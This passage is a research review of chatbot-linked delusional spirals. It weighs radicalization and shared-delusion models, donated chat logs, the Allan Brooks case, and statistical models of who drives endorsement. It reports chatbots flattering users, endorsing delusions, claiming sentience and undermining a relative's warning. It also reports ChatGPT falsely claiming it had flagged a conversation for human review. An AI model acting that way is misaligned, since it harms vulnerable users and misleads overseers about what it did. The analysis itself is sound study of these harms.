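In polls that McCauley and Moskalenko cite, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who have acted. Anyone who treated the opinion as a warning of violence would be wrong about 99 times out of 100, and would miss people who join terrorist groups for love, revenge or escape. *Radicalization into Violent Extremism I*, a review of the theories, likewise finds that many terrorists are not deeply ideological.

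People can also act long after they form an opinion. Humam al-Balawi wrote jihadist posts for months but did nothing violent until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. He had gained an opportunity, possibly without any change in his opinions. The danger could likewise rise while a chatbot user's beliefs stayed the same, for example if the user bought a plane ticket.

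Most stage models also rest on the histories of known extremists, which makes common experiences look like causes. Suppose 80% of extremists had a personal crisis beforehand, compared with 20% of everyone else, and one person in 10,000 becomes an extremist. Among a million people, 80 future extremists and about 200,000 others would have had a crisis. Only about one in 2,500 people who had a crisis would become an extremist, even though four out of five extremists' case histories would include a crisis.

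A better design compares extremists with similar people who stopped earlier. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a rare example by Bartlett, Birdwell and King (2010), who compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent radicals. Both groups felt excluded and distrusted the government, and many in both had been through an identity crisis. The terrorists understood Islam more simply and loathed Western society more, while the radicals were more likely to have joined protests, gone to university and held jobs. The identity crisis did little to distinguish the groups, even though it looks like a stage in the terrorists' histories.

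Research on chatbot delusions has the same weakness. Augustin and colleagues describe a model that Morrin and colleagues drew from 20 cases in the media, in which users start engaging with a chatbot, gradually lose contact with reality, and then behave harmfully. All 20 cases were serious enough to make the news. Nobody knows how many other heavy users started the same way and lost interest.

The order of the stages may also vary. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman found that some people adopted a radical ideology only after friends or relatives had brought them into a militant group. A chatbot user might likewise become attached to the chatbot first and accept its story later, or accept the story first and become attached because of it.

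### The YouTube rabbit hole

In the late 2010s, many people believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extremist ones. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues examined 330,925 videos from 349 channels and tracked who commented on them. Many people who commented on far-right videos had earlier commented on milder ones. This pattern looks like escalation, but comments can't show whether the recommendations caused it or viewers were looking for far-right videos anyway.

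In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues compared what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020 with their survey answers. A small group who had already scored high on racial and gender resentment did most of the watching of these channels. People who didn't subscribe to such channels rarely saw recommendations for them.

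In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues studied what YouTube users would have watched if they had followed only its recommendations. They built programs that replayed real users' viewing histories. Some programs then kept copying the user's choices, while others followed only recommendations. On average, the programs that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. When a program switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

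In four experiments, Liu, Hu and colleagues had nearly 9,000 people use an imitation of YouTube that offered either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant had little effect on their views about policy (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025).

These studies don't prove that YouTube's recommendations have no radicalizing effect. The company changed its recommendations in 2019, before much of this research, and a short experiment can't rule out effects that take months. An average over thousands of people would also hardly move if a handful changed drastically. But the studies are a good reason not to assume that a chatbot caused a user's messages to become more extreme, because the user may have been heading that way already.

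The comparison with chatbots is also limited because YouTube can recommend only videos that someone has made. A person who thinks strangers are sending them coded messages won't find a video that decodes their own mail, but a chatbot can write that explanation on request.

### Shared delusion and the effect of separation

In 1877, the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, or shared delusion, in which a person with a delusion passes it on to someone close to them. They thought this required a dominant partner and a more passive one, a long time living together in isolation, and a story that was at least possible and appealed to both people's hopes or fears. They advised separating the pair.

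Alexander Gralnick's 1942 review of 103 cases, *Folie à deux*, distinguished several types of shared delusion. In *folie imposée*, the second person gives up the delusion soon after being separated from the first. In *folie communiquée*, the second person resists for a long time, then adopts the delusion and keeps it even after they are separated.

These types resemble two possibilities from the mathematical models. In the first, the partner's influence sustains the belief, which fades when the influence stops. In the second, the person resists for a while and then changes lastingly, as a tipping point with hysteresis would produce. But the person who took on the belief may also have had an illness of their own, especially since many of the pairs were close relatives. Later reviews found that separation alone was often not enough. Because doctors commonly gave medication at the same time,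 recoveries after separation don't show which treatment worked.

Augustin and colleagues accept *folie à deux* only as a metaphor for what happens between users and chatbots. A chatbot has no delusion of its own to pass on, and the story develops from both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. In many cases, the user also supplies the first version of the belief, which makes the user more like the dominant partner than the passive one. This weakens the usual argument for taking the chatbot away, because separation was supposed to cure the passive partner, while the dominant partner usually stayed ill.

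The clinical evidence on chatbots is too limited to settle this. Augustin and colleagues cite a published case in which a patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot. The patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, so it is unclear what the chatbot contributed to the relapse.

### Conrad's phases

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad proposed a sequence of phases for delusions that begin in one person. *Die beginnende Schizophrenie* (1958) drew on more than a hundred soldiers he saw in a military hospital during the Second World War. In the first phase, *trema*, an actor's word for stage fright, the patient feels tense and senses that something is about to happen. Next comes *apophany*, or revelation, when ordinary things such as a passing car or a stranger's cough suddenly take on a special meaning. In a closely related state, *anastrophe*, the patient feels that everything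 revolves around them. Some patients go on to a severe breakdown of thought and speech, and later phases bring partial recovery.

If Conrad was right, tracking a user's beliefs would miss the start of a delusion. During trema, the user has not yet formed a belief to rate, so daily ratings would stay flat and then jump. The user's sleep, mood and vague sense that things are significant would change before the ratings did.

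But Conrad reconstructed the phases from patients who had already become psychotic. Psychiatrists now also follow people with milder early symptoms to see who develops psychosis. Salazar de Pablo, Radua and colleagues (2021) pooled such studies in *Probability of Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk* and found that about a quarter developed psychosis within three years. So most people who seem to be in an early phase don't reach the next one in that time.

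Conrad's phases may also apply to only some chatbot users. For catalyst cases, in which the user had no earlier illness, Augustin and colleagues consider models of schizophrenia less relevant than research on conspiracy beliefs and cults. Scientific American reports that Morrin's team found three common themes in its 17 cases: a revelation about the nature of reality, a belief that the AI was sentient or divine, and a romantic or other attachment to it. The revelations sound like apophany, but that doesn't show that the users went through the same phases beforehand.

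### Two accounts of the feedback loop

Two papers from 2026 describe a loop between user and chatbot rather than a fixed order of stages. *Technological folie à deux*, by Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues, calls this loop *bidirectional belief amplification*. The user voices a belief, the chatbot's reply supports it, and the user becomes more certain and states it more strongly. That stronger statement becomes part of the chatbot's input and shapes its next reply.

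The researchers tested the idea by having one copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play the chatbot. The employee began each conversation by asking whether colleagues had left them out of lunch on purpose. The employee's level of paranoia varied between conversations, and the chatbot had one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and a third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

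Across 300 conversations, paranoia in one party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, after adjusting for each party's own earlier level. The coefficient was 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. If these are points on the rating scale, one extra point of paranoia in a user's message predicts about 0.17 extra points in that user's next message through the chatbot's reply (0.45 × 0.37).

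That alone is far below the feedback gain of 1 that a tipping point requires, but users also carry paranoia over from their own previous message. If 80% carried over, a rise in paranoia would still fade, because 0.80 and 0.17 add up to less than 1, but if 90% did, it would grow. So even when user and chatbot influence each other, paranoia could either fade or grow. The experiment is also weak evidence about people, since a language model played the user and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

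The paper by Augustin and colleagues, published in June 2026, is the source of the "amplification spiral", a name they took from people who had been through one. They propose that three features of chatbots combine:

- *Linguistic alignment* means that the chatbot copies the user's wording and style. When a user in a panic wrote in short sentences to the chatbot Gemini, its usually long replies became short too.
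- *Hyperpersonalized generation* means that it produces new content out of the user's own history and ideas. One user asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages, and the reply found references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies.
- *Sycophancy* adds approval. The replies to the same user included "Great eye".

The exchange about the receipt shows why agreement may not be the whole mechanism. The chatbot's reply gave the user several new suspicions in addition to the one he started with.

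Augustin and colleagues also cite research in which models became more sycophantic when users stated their beliefs with more certainty and in the first person. That link is necessary for a feedback loop, in which a user who grows more certain gets more agreement. But they present the spiral as a hypothesis. There is some evidence for each of the three features but none yet for their combined effect on delusions, and no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The account also gives no rates or thresholds, so it is consistent with belief strengthening steadily, strengthening and then leveling off, or shifting suddenly.

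### What carries over to a chatbot

| | Extremist group | Shared delusion | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the belief | The group's ideology | The dominant partner | Often the user, with additions from the replies |
| Goal | Winning supporters for a cause | Usually none beyond being believed | No cause; training favors replies that people like |
| Availability | Meetings and online contact | Often a shared home | Any hour, for as long as the user keeps writing |
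| Response to the other person | Leaders defend a doctrine | The passive partner adopts the story | Replies adapt to each message |
| Cost of leaving | Lost friends and status | A broken family tie | No group to lose, but possibly a felt relationship |

Chatbot conversations lack several causes of radicalization that depend on a group, including competition for status among members and rivalry with other groups. They also have no recruiter planning what the user should believe next, so chatbot users are less likely than recruits to go through a fixed sequence of stages.

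Reversals could be more common with chatbots because they adapt to the user. A recruiter answers doubts with arguments, but chatbots give way too readily when users challenge them, according to *Technological folie à deux*. Users can also start a new chat or tell the chatbot to behave differently. But chatbots don't always give way. ChatGPT's replies to Micky Small became more insistent when Small asked whether the promised soulmate was real.

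Friends get tired or irritated and change the subject, which gives a belief time to fade. A chatbot is always available, so a conversation with it can continue without those breaks. Augustin and colleagues mention a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking with a chatbot.

Isolation is the best-supported prediction from radicalization research. *Technological folie à deux* cites two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, a link that came mainly from the most isolated participants. But this may be because lonely people use chatbots more, and neither loneliness nor dependence is a delusion.

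It is plausible that a crisis comes first, but this is almost untested. Case reports mention sleep loss, drug use and distress, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether these are more common among the people in the reports than among other users. The evidence on extremists' personal crises has the same problem. If Wiktorowicz's findings carry over, researchers should also look for crises that precede recovery. Small's second disappointment, at the bookstore, could count as one.

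In many reported cases, users take on a new identity or mission, which the quest for significance could explain. Someone who feels humiliated might respond more strongly to a chatbot that calls them uniquely gifted. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which some users repeatedly sought validation for grandiose spiritual identities. Severe distortion of reality appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Nobody has yet measured users' sense of significance beforehand to test whether it predicts who comes to believe such praise from a chatbot.

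There is no comparable evidence that users pass through set stages, that a strong belief leads to action, or that removing the chatbot ends the belief. Researchers can at least use donated chat logs to put some of these events in order, such as whether a user began talking about a mission before or after they stopped mentioning friends.

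## What donated chat logs show

In March 2026, Moore and colleagues published an analysis of chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, and others had appeared in widely read news stories. They are a small part of the known cases, since the project had documented almost 300 according to Chandra and colleagues, and all were willing to share very private messages. One had died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

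The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067. Two users account for nearly half of all the messages, and five contributed only one conversation each. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

Many of the stories begin with ordinary tasks. One user wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was discussing physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, and nine discussed AI sentience at length. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) surveyed users and people close to them and collected 185 accounts. Of the 102 cases with delusions, 46% involved belief in AI consciousness, but only 16% involved a scientific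 discovery. How common each kind of belief appears therefore depends on where researchers find cases and how they classify them.

### What the codes counted

Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as romantic interest or a claim of sentience. A language model scored every message from 0 to 10 on each code that applied to its sender, and a code counted as present if its score was above a cutoff. The table gives average rates across users for six of the codes. The last column shows how many of the model's flags at least two of three human raters agreed with in a small test.

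| Sender | What the message does | Share of that sender's messages | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot | Praises or encourages the user's views | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot | Gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot | Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot | Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
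| Chatbot | Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The sentience figure is the most reliable of these. The figure for grand significance could be far too high. If only 4 in 13 of the model's flags were correct across all the logs, the true rate would be closer to 12%, plus any cases the model missed. But the human raters barely agreed with one another on that code, so it is unclear whose judgment to trust.

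Across all 28 codes, the model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of the test messages. In the half that Moore and colleagues drew at random, the model caught 19 of 25 real instances (76%, compared with 96% in the whole test) and raised 30 false alarms. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

The two published figures for the share of chatbot messages with at least one marker of sycophancy are more than 70% and more than 80%. Both are high, but one of the six markers is restating the user's words, which good listeners also do. Nobody checked ordinary conversations with GPT-4o for these markers, so we don't know how much of this behavior was specific to the spirals.

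The chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users did. This is only weak evidence that the chatbots were leading, because their messages are usually much longer, so each one has more chances to contain an endorsement. Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the same logs to study who was influencing whom.

### Romance, sentience and long conversations

Conversations ran more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after one in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but this association alone doesn't establish that.

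Moore and colleagues counted how many messages followed each message in the same conversation, then compared messages with and without a given code. They adjusted for each message's position as a fraction of the conversation's length. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, while one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. At the same fraction, a message has more messages after it only if the conversation is longer. The result therefore mostly means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, and it can't show that they make conversations longer.

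The link between romance and longer conversations has several possible explanations. A declaration of love from the chatbot may persuade a user to stay. A long conversation also gives romance more time to develop, and Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as it goes on. Or users who write love messages may also tend to keep one chat going for weeks. The analysis doesn't adjust for such differences between users. A fairer comparison would take one user's conversations that reached, say, message 50 and check whether those that had already turned romantic lasted longer. Only an experiment that randomly varied the chatbot's replies could properly separate cause from effect.

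Another analysis found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Users' endorsements of delusions then fell to about 0.4 times their usual level. A drop in endorsements may therefore reflect a change of topic to romance rather than growing doubt.

### Allan Brooks, day by day

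The best-documented single case is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who believed he and ChatGPT had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times report syndicated in DT Next, draws on his full chat history. Over three weeks in May 2025, Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, in over 5,000 exchanges. That is about 18 words per message from Brooks and 200 per reply. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives many of the dates.

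On May 6, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation moved to physics, and he said mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, considers this the turning point, because ChatGPT's replies, fairly straightforward until then, became flattering. By midnight Brooks was asking whether he sounded delusional.

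The claims then grew larger. By May 8, ChatGPT was telling Brooks that the theory was worth patenting. Within another week, it claimed that the two of them had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and on May 15 Brooks began warning security agencies. Later replies added claims about levitation, communication with animals and a decoded message from aliens. Brooks's belief therefore changed in content as well as in confidence.

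He also asked for a reality check more than 50 times. The table lists the main moments of doubt and what followed each.

| Date | Source of doubt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Brooks asks ChatGPT whether he sounds delusional | The reply is "Not even remotely crazy", and he carries on |
| May 13 | He asks whether the theory exists only inside a role-playing loop | The reply denies it, and two days later he contacts the agencies |
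| Around May 17 | He consults Google's Gemini, then tells ChatGPT "This can't be real" | Gemini compares him to Einstein if the theory works; ChatGPT compliments him, and he recovers his confidence |
| Around the same time | His brother tells him to snap out of it | ChatGPT's reply argues that the brother is mistaken, and Brooks plays the project down to him |
| May 24 | No expert has confirmed the theory, and he consults Gemini again | Gemini puts the odds near 0%, and the belief collapses |

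Each of the first four rows might mark a point where Brooks's confidence fell and ChatGPT's reply restored it. But he may also have stayed fairly sure throughout and asked mainly because he liked the answer, or he may have been unsure for most of the three weeks. The transcript fits all three of these very different trajectories because nobody asked him to rate his confidence at the time.

His actions don't show how convinced he was either. He wrote to the National Security Agency under his own name, but he might have felt obliged to do that even if he saw only a 10% chance that global encryption had failed.

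### The check that ended it

The Times attributes Gemini's success to a fresh start. Gemini received the whole fantastic story in one message, while ChatGPT had built on it piece by piece. The reporters tested this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fewer than 20 messages from the middle of the conversation. Both continued much as ChatGPT had, affirming the supposed breakthrough.

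But switching from ChatGPT to another chatbot wasn't enough on its own. According to Milton, Brooks came away encouraged the first time he consulted Gemini, and later realized that he had asked leading questions. On May 24 he instead described a hypothetical discovery and asked how likely it was to be wrong.

His belief may already have been weakening by then. Michigan Public reports that he started to become less certain when nobody answered his messages. This could be why he asked a neutral question, in which case the Gemini check was partly a result of his doubt as well as the cause of his final loss of belief. He spent about half an hour copying each chatbot's arguments to the other until ChatGPT conceded that the theory was false. In the nine days before that, only one of the experts he contacted had replied, and that one soon stopped. The drop in his belief looks sudden in the log,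 where the missing replies left no messages to label.

Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of mania with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. But his own therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. If Vasan is right, some of the escalation may reflect the course of a manic episode, which can accelerate and end independently of the chat.

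### What the safety classifiers flagged

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read the logs with Brooks's permission and published his analysis as *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He ran automatic classifiers on one conversation of more than 200 messages, and they flagged "unwavering agreement" with Brooks in 86% of ChatGPT's messages and affirmation of his uniqueness in 91%. Futurism notes that OpenAI developed these classifiers and released them as part of research with MIT.

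Adler concludes that OpenAI could have noticed the problem. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". With rates this high, it is hard to argue that the pattern was too subtle to detect. But a flag that appears on nine messages out of ten can't show when Brooks's belief changed, and it describes ChatGPT's behavior rather than his. Its usefulness as a warning would also depend on how often it appears in harmless chats.

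Adler found that ChatGPT continued to give Brooks false information after he stopped believing in the mathematics. When Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it repeatedly replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, whose first answers included instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

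### How people enter and leave

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine members of an online community for people who had been through such a spiral. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Participants often started with practical work, then moved toward emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. Several came to think the chatbot was sentient or alive, and some became attached to it, romantically or otherwise, without intending to. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a similar path from practical use to a consuming fixation in some of the 17 press cases that Morrin's team examined.

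Most people probably begin with practical tasks, so starting that way is little help in predicting who will spiral. A turn toward emotional support or grand theories may be a better predictor, though plenty of people use chatbots for those too.

*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a 2026 conference poster by Yang and colleagues, reports that interviewees had often dismissed the concerns of people around them, including family. It also describes "the break", when an episode ended. Looking back, people used phrases like "I was just wrong". One took up activities unrelated to technology, another tried to get the chatbot to help analyze the spiral, and a third intended to keep using chatbots because they were so useful for work.

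Milton describes two other members of the Human Line Project who took much longer than Brooks to give up their beliefs. Joe Alary spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that had convinced him he was close to a grand theory of physics. He still believed this after a stay in a psychiatric ward, and gave up only after programmers he had hired told him that his files contained meaningless code. ChatGPT called Tom Millar a visionary physicist in the spring of 2025. He also spent time in a psychiatric ward, and realized that his theory was nonsense only in October, after his wife left him.

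Brooks and Alary kept their beliefs after a relative's warning or a hospital stay, but not after a specific test of the claim from outside the conversation. The same is true of Micky Small's second trip to meet a soulmate. A brother who says "snap out of it" is giving an opinion about the person, which a chatbot can explain away. It is much harder to explain away a programmer opening the file and finding nothing in it. Millar's case fits less well, because a divorce or separation doesn't test a claim about physics.

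These accounts may also make exits look more sudden than they were, because people remember a dramatic day better than weeks of growing unease, and journalists look for dramatic scenes. The accounts may also miss people who gradually lost interest or who still believe, since neither group would see much reason to join a support group.

### One conversation in 1,300

Company data can show how common such conversations are, though in much less detail. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated and summarized the conversations to protect users' privacy.

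The study looked for "disempowerment", which includes being led to false beliefs and handing moral judgments or personal decisions over to the chatbot. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had the potential to severely distort the user's view of reality. In these, the chatbot confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. About one in 2,100 conversations (0.048%) contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted view, such as ending a relationship because of it.

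These are rates per conversation, and they can't be converted into rates per user without knowing how the severe conversations are distributed among users. Suppose each user has 100 conversations a year. If the severe ones are spread at random, about 7% of users will have at least one that year. If they all come from users whose every conversation is severe, only 0.076% of users will.

The ratings are also rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every case except the severe ones, which matter most here.

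Most groups of conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorting reality showed escalation, meaning that the distortion spread to more beliefs or became more extreme. Where users handed over moral judgments or decisions, the usual pattern was stable, so the model that assigned these labels wasn't labeling everything as escalation. But it labeled written summaries of whole groups of conversations, so "escalating" could describe a steady increase or a single jump.

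A summary of conversations about persecution lists "am I crazy?" among the phrases users wrote to seek validation, but reporters treated nearly the same question from Brooks as a sign of doubt. Before counting reversals in a log, researchers would have to decide whether a user asking this is seeking validation or expressing doubt, perhaps by checking whether the user then does anything to test the belief.

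Most users who adopted a distorted view still held it when the conversation ended. This doesn't show that such beliefs last, because privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations. If a Claude user had gone through something like Brooks's three weeks, it would have appeared in the data as separate conversations by unconnected people. A user who recovered a month later would also usually have no reason to return to the conversation and say so.

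Anthropic was also studying its own product, and Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies tend to publish findings that reflect well on them. Some of Anthropic's findings were unflattering, however. Among conversations that users had submitted with feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could reflect a change in who sends feedback. Users also gave conversations with that potential a thumbs-up more often than average.

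### Why the logs can't yet settle the shape

Everyone who donated a log had ended up in serious trouble, and that alone would make escalation look typical. Suppose 1,000 users' beliefs each move 100 times, with a step up or down equally likely each time. About 28 users will finish at least 20 steps above where they started. A researcher who saw only those 28 logs would see beliefs rise in every one and might conclude that the chatbot had caused it. Logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm would show how often beliefs rise partway and then fall back.

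The logs also leave out most of the user's life. Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic, and his best friend told him "You might be onto something!" Someone reading only the chat could attribute all of Brooks's confidence to ChatGPT, when part of it came from his friends, and could also miss his lost sleep and cannabis use.

Even the chat may be incomplete. ChatGPT users can edit a message or ask for a new reply, and each attempt creates a separate branch. Moore and colleagues had to keep one branch and discard the others. If a user got a skeptical reply and regenerated it until a supportive one appeared, the analysis would contain only the supportive one.

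Moore and colleagues published totals for each code rather than a curve for each user. Such curves could be drawn, but only 11 of the 19 logs have dates, so nobody can tell whether a change in the other eight took an evening or a month.

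## Who influences whom: a model fitted to delusional conversations

Mehta and colleagues looked at the order in which users and chatbots endorsed delusions, because totals from the donated logs can't show which side was leading. They fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from the same 19 people, using labels that they and Moore's team had developed. Ten people had talked mostly with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5. The chatbot model is unknown for the other eight.

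### Four pathways

For each message, the statistical model estimates the probability of an endorsement from the earlier endorsements in the same conversation. Influence can travel along four pathways:

- *Reinforcement*: the chatbot's endorsements make the user's later ones more likely.
- *Entrenchment*: the user's endorsements make the user's own later ones more likely.
- *Mirroring*: the user's endorsements make the chatbot's later ones more likely.
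- *Self-consistency*: the chatbot's endorsements make its own later ones more likely.

Numbering the pathways 1 to 4 in that order, the two equations are

user's log-odds of endorsing = *a* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

chatbot's log-odds of endorsing = *c* + *β*₃*z*₃ + *β*₄*z*₄.

Here *a* and *c* are baselines, the log-odds when no earlier endorsement has any influence left. Each *z* is the influence that has built up along one pathway, and *β* is the strength that converts it into log-odds. Before each new message from the side being influenced, *z* changes as follows:

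new *z* = e^−*λ* × (old *z* + *u*).

Here *u* is the number of endorsements that have arrived along that pathway since that side's last update, normally 0 or 1 when the two sides take turns. Influence fades at the decay rate *λ*, with a half-life of ln(2)/*λ* messages from the side being influenced. Endorsements in quick succession add up because each arrives before the influence of the last has faded. Every *z* resets to zero when a new conversation starts.

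The baselines and strengths vary from person to person, but the decay rates are the same for everyone. The average baseline in log-odds is −2.87 for users (a probability of 5.4%) and −2.56 for chatbots (7.2%). The table gives the other estimates. Its last two columns, calculated from *β* and *λ*, show how much one endorsement adds to the log-odds for the next message it can affect and for all later messages combined.

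| Pathway | Strength *β* (standard deviation between people) | Decay rate *λ* | Half-life in messages | Added to next message | Added in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 (0.63) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| User to self | 1.01 (0.46) | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.00 |
| User to chatbot | 2.57 (3.77) | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.24 (0.39) | 0.27 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 4.00 |

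### One endorsement and the next three turns

Suppose a conversation with average settings opens with a user message that endorses a delusion. The table shows the probability that each of the next three turns also endorses one. The last row applies if the user's second message doesn't endorse a delusion.

| Turn | No earlier endorsement | Only the user's first message endorsed | The chatbot's first reply endorsed too |
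|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbot's reply | 7.2% | 12.2% | – |
| 2. User's next message | 5.4% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| 3. Chatbot's next reply | 7.2% | 8.1% | 18.5% |

By the third turn, the user's message has almost no effect on the chatbot, raising the probability only from 7.2% to 8.1%. If the chatbot's first reply was also an endorsement, the probability is 18.5%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the chatbot's influence on itself.

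That influence accumulates. After three endorsing replies in a row, the chance of a fourth is about 42%, even if the user has endorsed nothing. As the run continues, that chance rises and eventually levels off at about 81%.

### Brief pushes and a long memory

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to cause sharp, short rises in delusional content, while the chatbot keeps it going. They compare the chatbot to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that continues turning after a push.

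The evidence is stronger for the flywheel, the chatbot's influence on itself. The researchers calculated the influence along each pathway at every message in the logs. On average, the chatbot's earlier endorsements added 1.08 to the log-odds that it would endorse again. The other three pathways averaged between 0.25 and 0.39. For about a quarter of messages, the chatbot's self-influence was above 2, which multiplies the odds of an endorsement by at least 7.4. The user's self-influence was that high for only 2.8% of messages. The chatbot's self-influence also lasted longer, with a detectable correlation across 17 messages, compared with 9 for the user's.

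This fits how chatbots work, since their input includes their own earlier replies. It also fits Luthra's finding that models criticize a delusion in isolation but affirm it again within a conversation. Most discussion of these cases has blamed sycophancy, a response to the user, but if Mehta and colleagues are right, a chatbot could stop flattering people and still prolong a delusion it had already endorsed. They recommend testing whether chatbots can recover from their own bad replies, as well as how chatbots respond to a deluded user.

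The claim about sharp pushes from users is less well supported. The influence has a strength of 2.57, but more than three-quarters of it fades before the chatbot's next reply. The remaining 0.59 is barely more than the 0.53 that a chatbot's endorsement adds to the user's next message. Mehta and colleagues write that the confidence intervals for all four pathways exclude zero, but their table gives an interval for this one of −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero.

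The strength of mirroring also varies widely between users. If it follows a normal distribution, as the model assumes, it is negative for about a quarter of users, meaning that their endorsements made the chatbot's next endorsement less likely. The large effects may therefore come from a few users. Across the logs, mirroring raised the chatbot's log-odds of endorsement by more than 2 for 3.5% of messages, while reinforcement raised users' log-odds by that much for 0.8%.

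The chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot, but its half-life is less than one user message. By the user's third message after an endorsement, it adds only about 0.09. The model therefore describes effects that fade within a few messages, and is little help in explaining a conviction that takes three weeks to form.

### Removing the chatbot's influence on the user

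Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot influences the user at all by fitting a second version of the model without the reinforcement pathway. In this version, the chatbot can echo the user, but the user's endorsements depend only on their own baseline and history.

They then compared how probable the actual messages were under each version. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of that probability, was −128,601.92 for the full model and −130,105.75 for the reduced one. The test statistic is twice the difference, about 3,008. If the extra pathway had no predictive value, it would exceed 16.3 in about one in a thousand tests.

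The chatbot's past endorsements almost certainly help to predict the user's next one, but only slightly. Across 180,921 user messages, the full model gave what the user actually did a probability about 0.8% higher on average, which is like going from 80% to 80.7%. With this much data, even a small improvement in prediction produces an enormous test statistic.

Both models in the comparison also give each user one fixed baseline for the entire log, even if the user was skeptical in the first week and convinced in the third. The full model can partly make up for this by using the chatbot's recent endorsements as a proxy for time. A better comparison would be with a model that leaves out the chatbot's influence but lets the user's baseline drift.

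### Whether the fitted model tips

The fitted model includes feedback, so it could in principle have two stable states, like some of the theoretical models discussed earlier. The rough calculation below uses the published estimates but is not a result from the paper.

Suppose the two sides take turns and a conversation is long enough for the rates of endorsement to settle. If a share *p* of one side's messages endorse a delusion, the average influence along a pathway from that side is *p*/(e^*λ* − 1). Replacing each *z* with its average gives

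user's log-odds = −2.87 + 0.92 × chatbot's rate + 3.00 × user's rate

chatbot's log-odds = −2.56 + 0.76 × user's rate + 4.00 × chatbot's rate.

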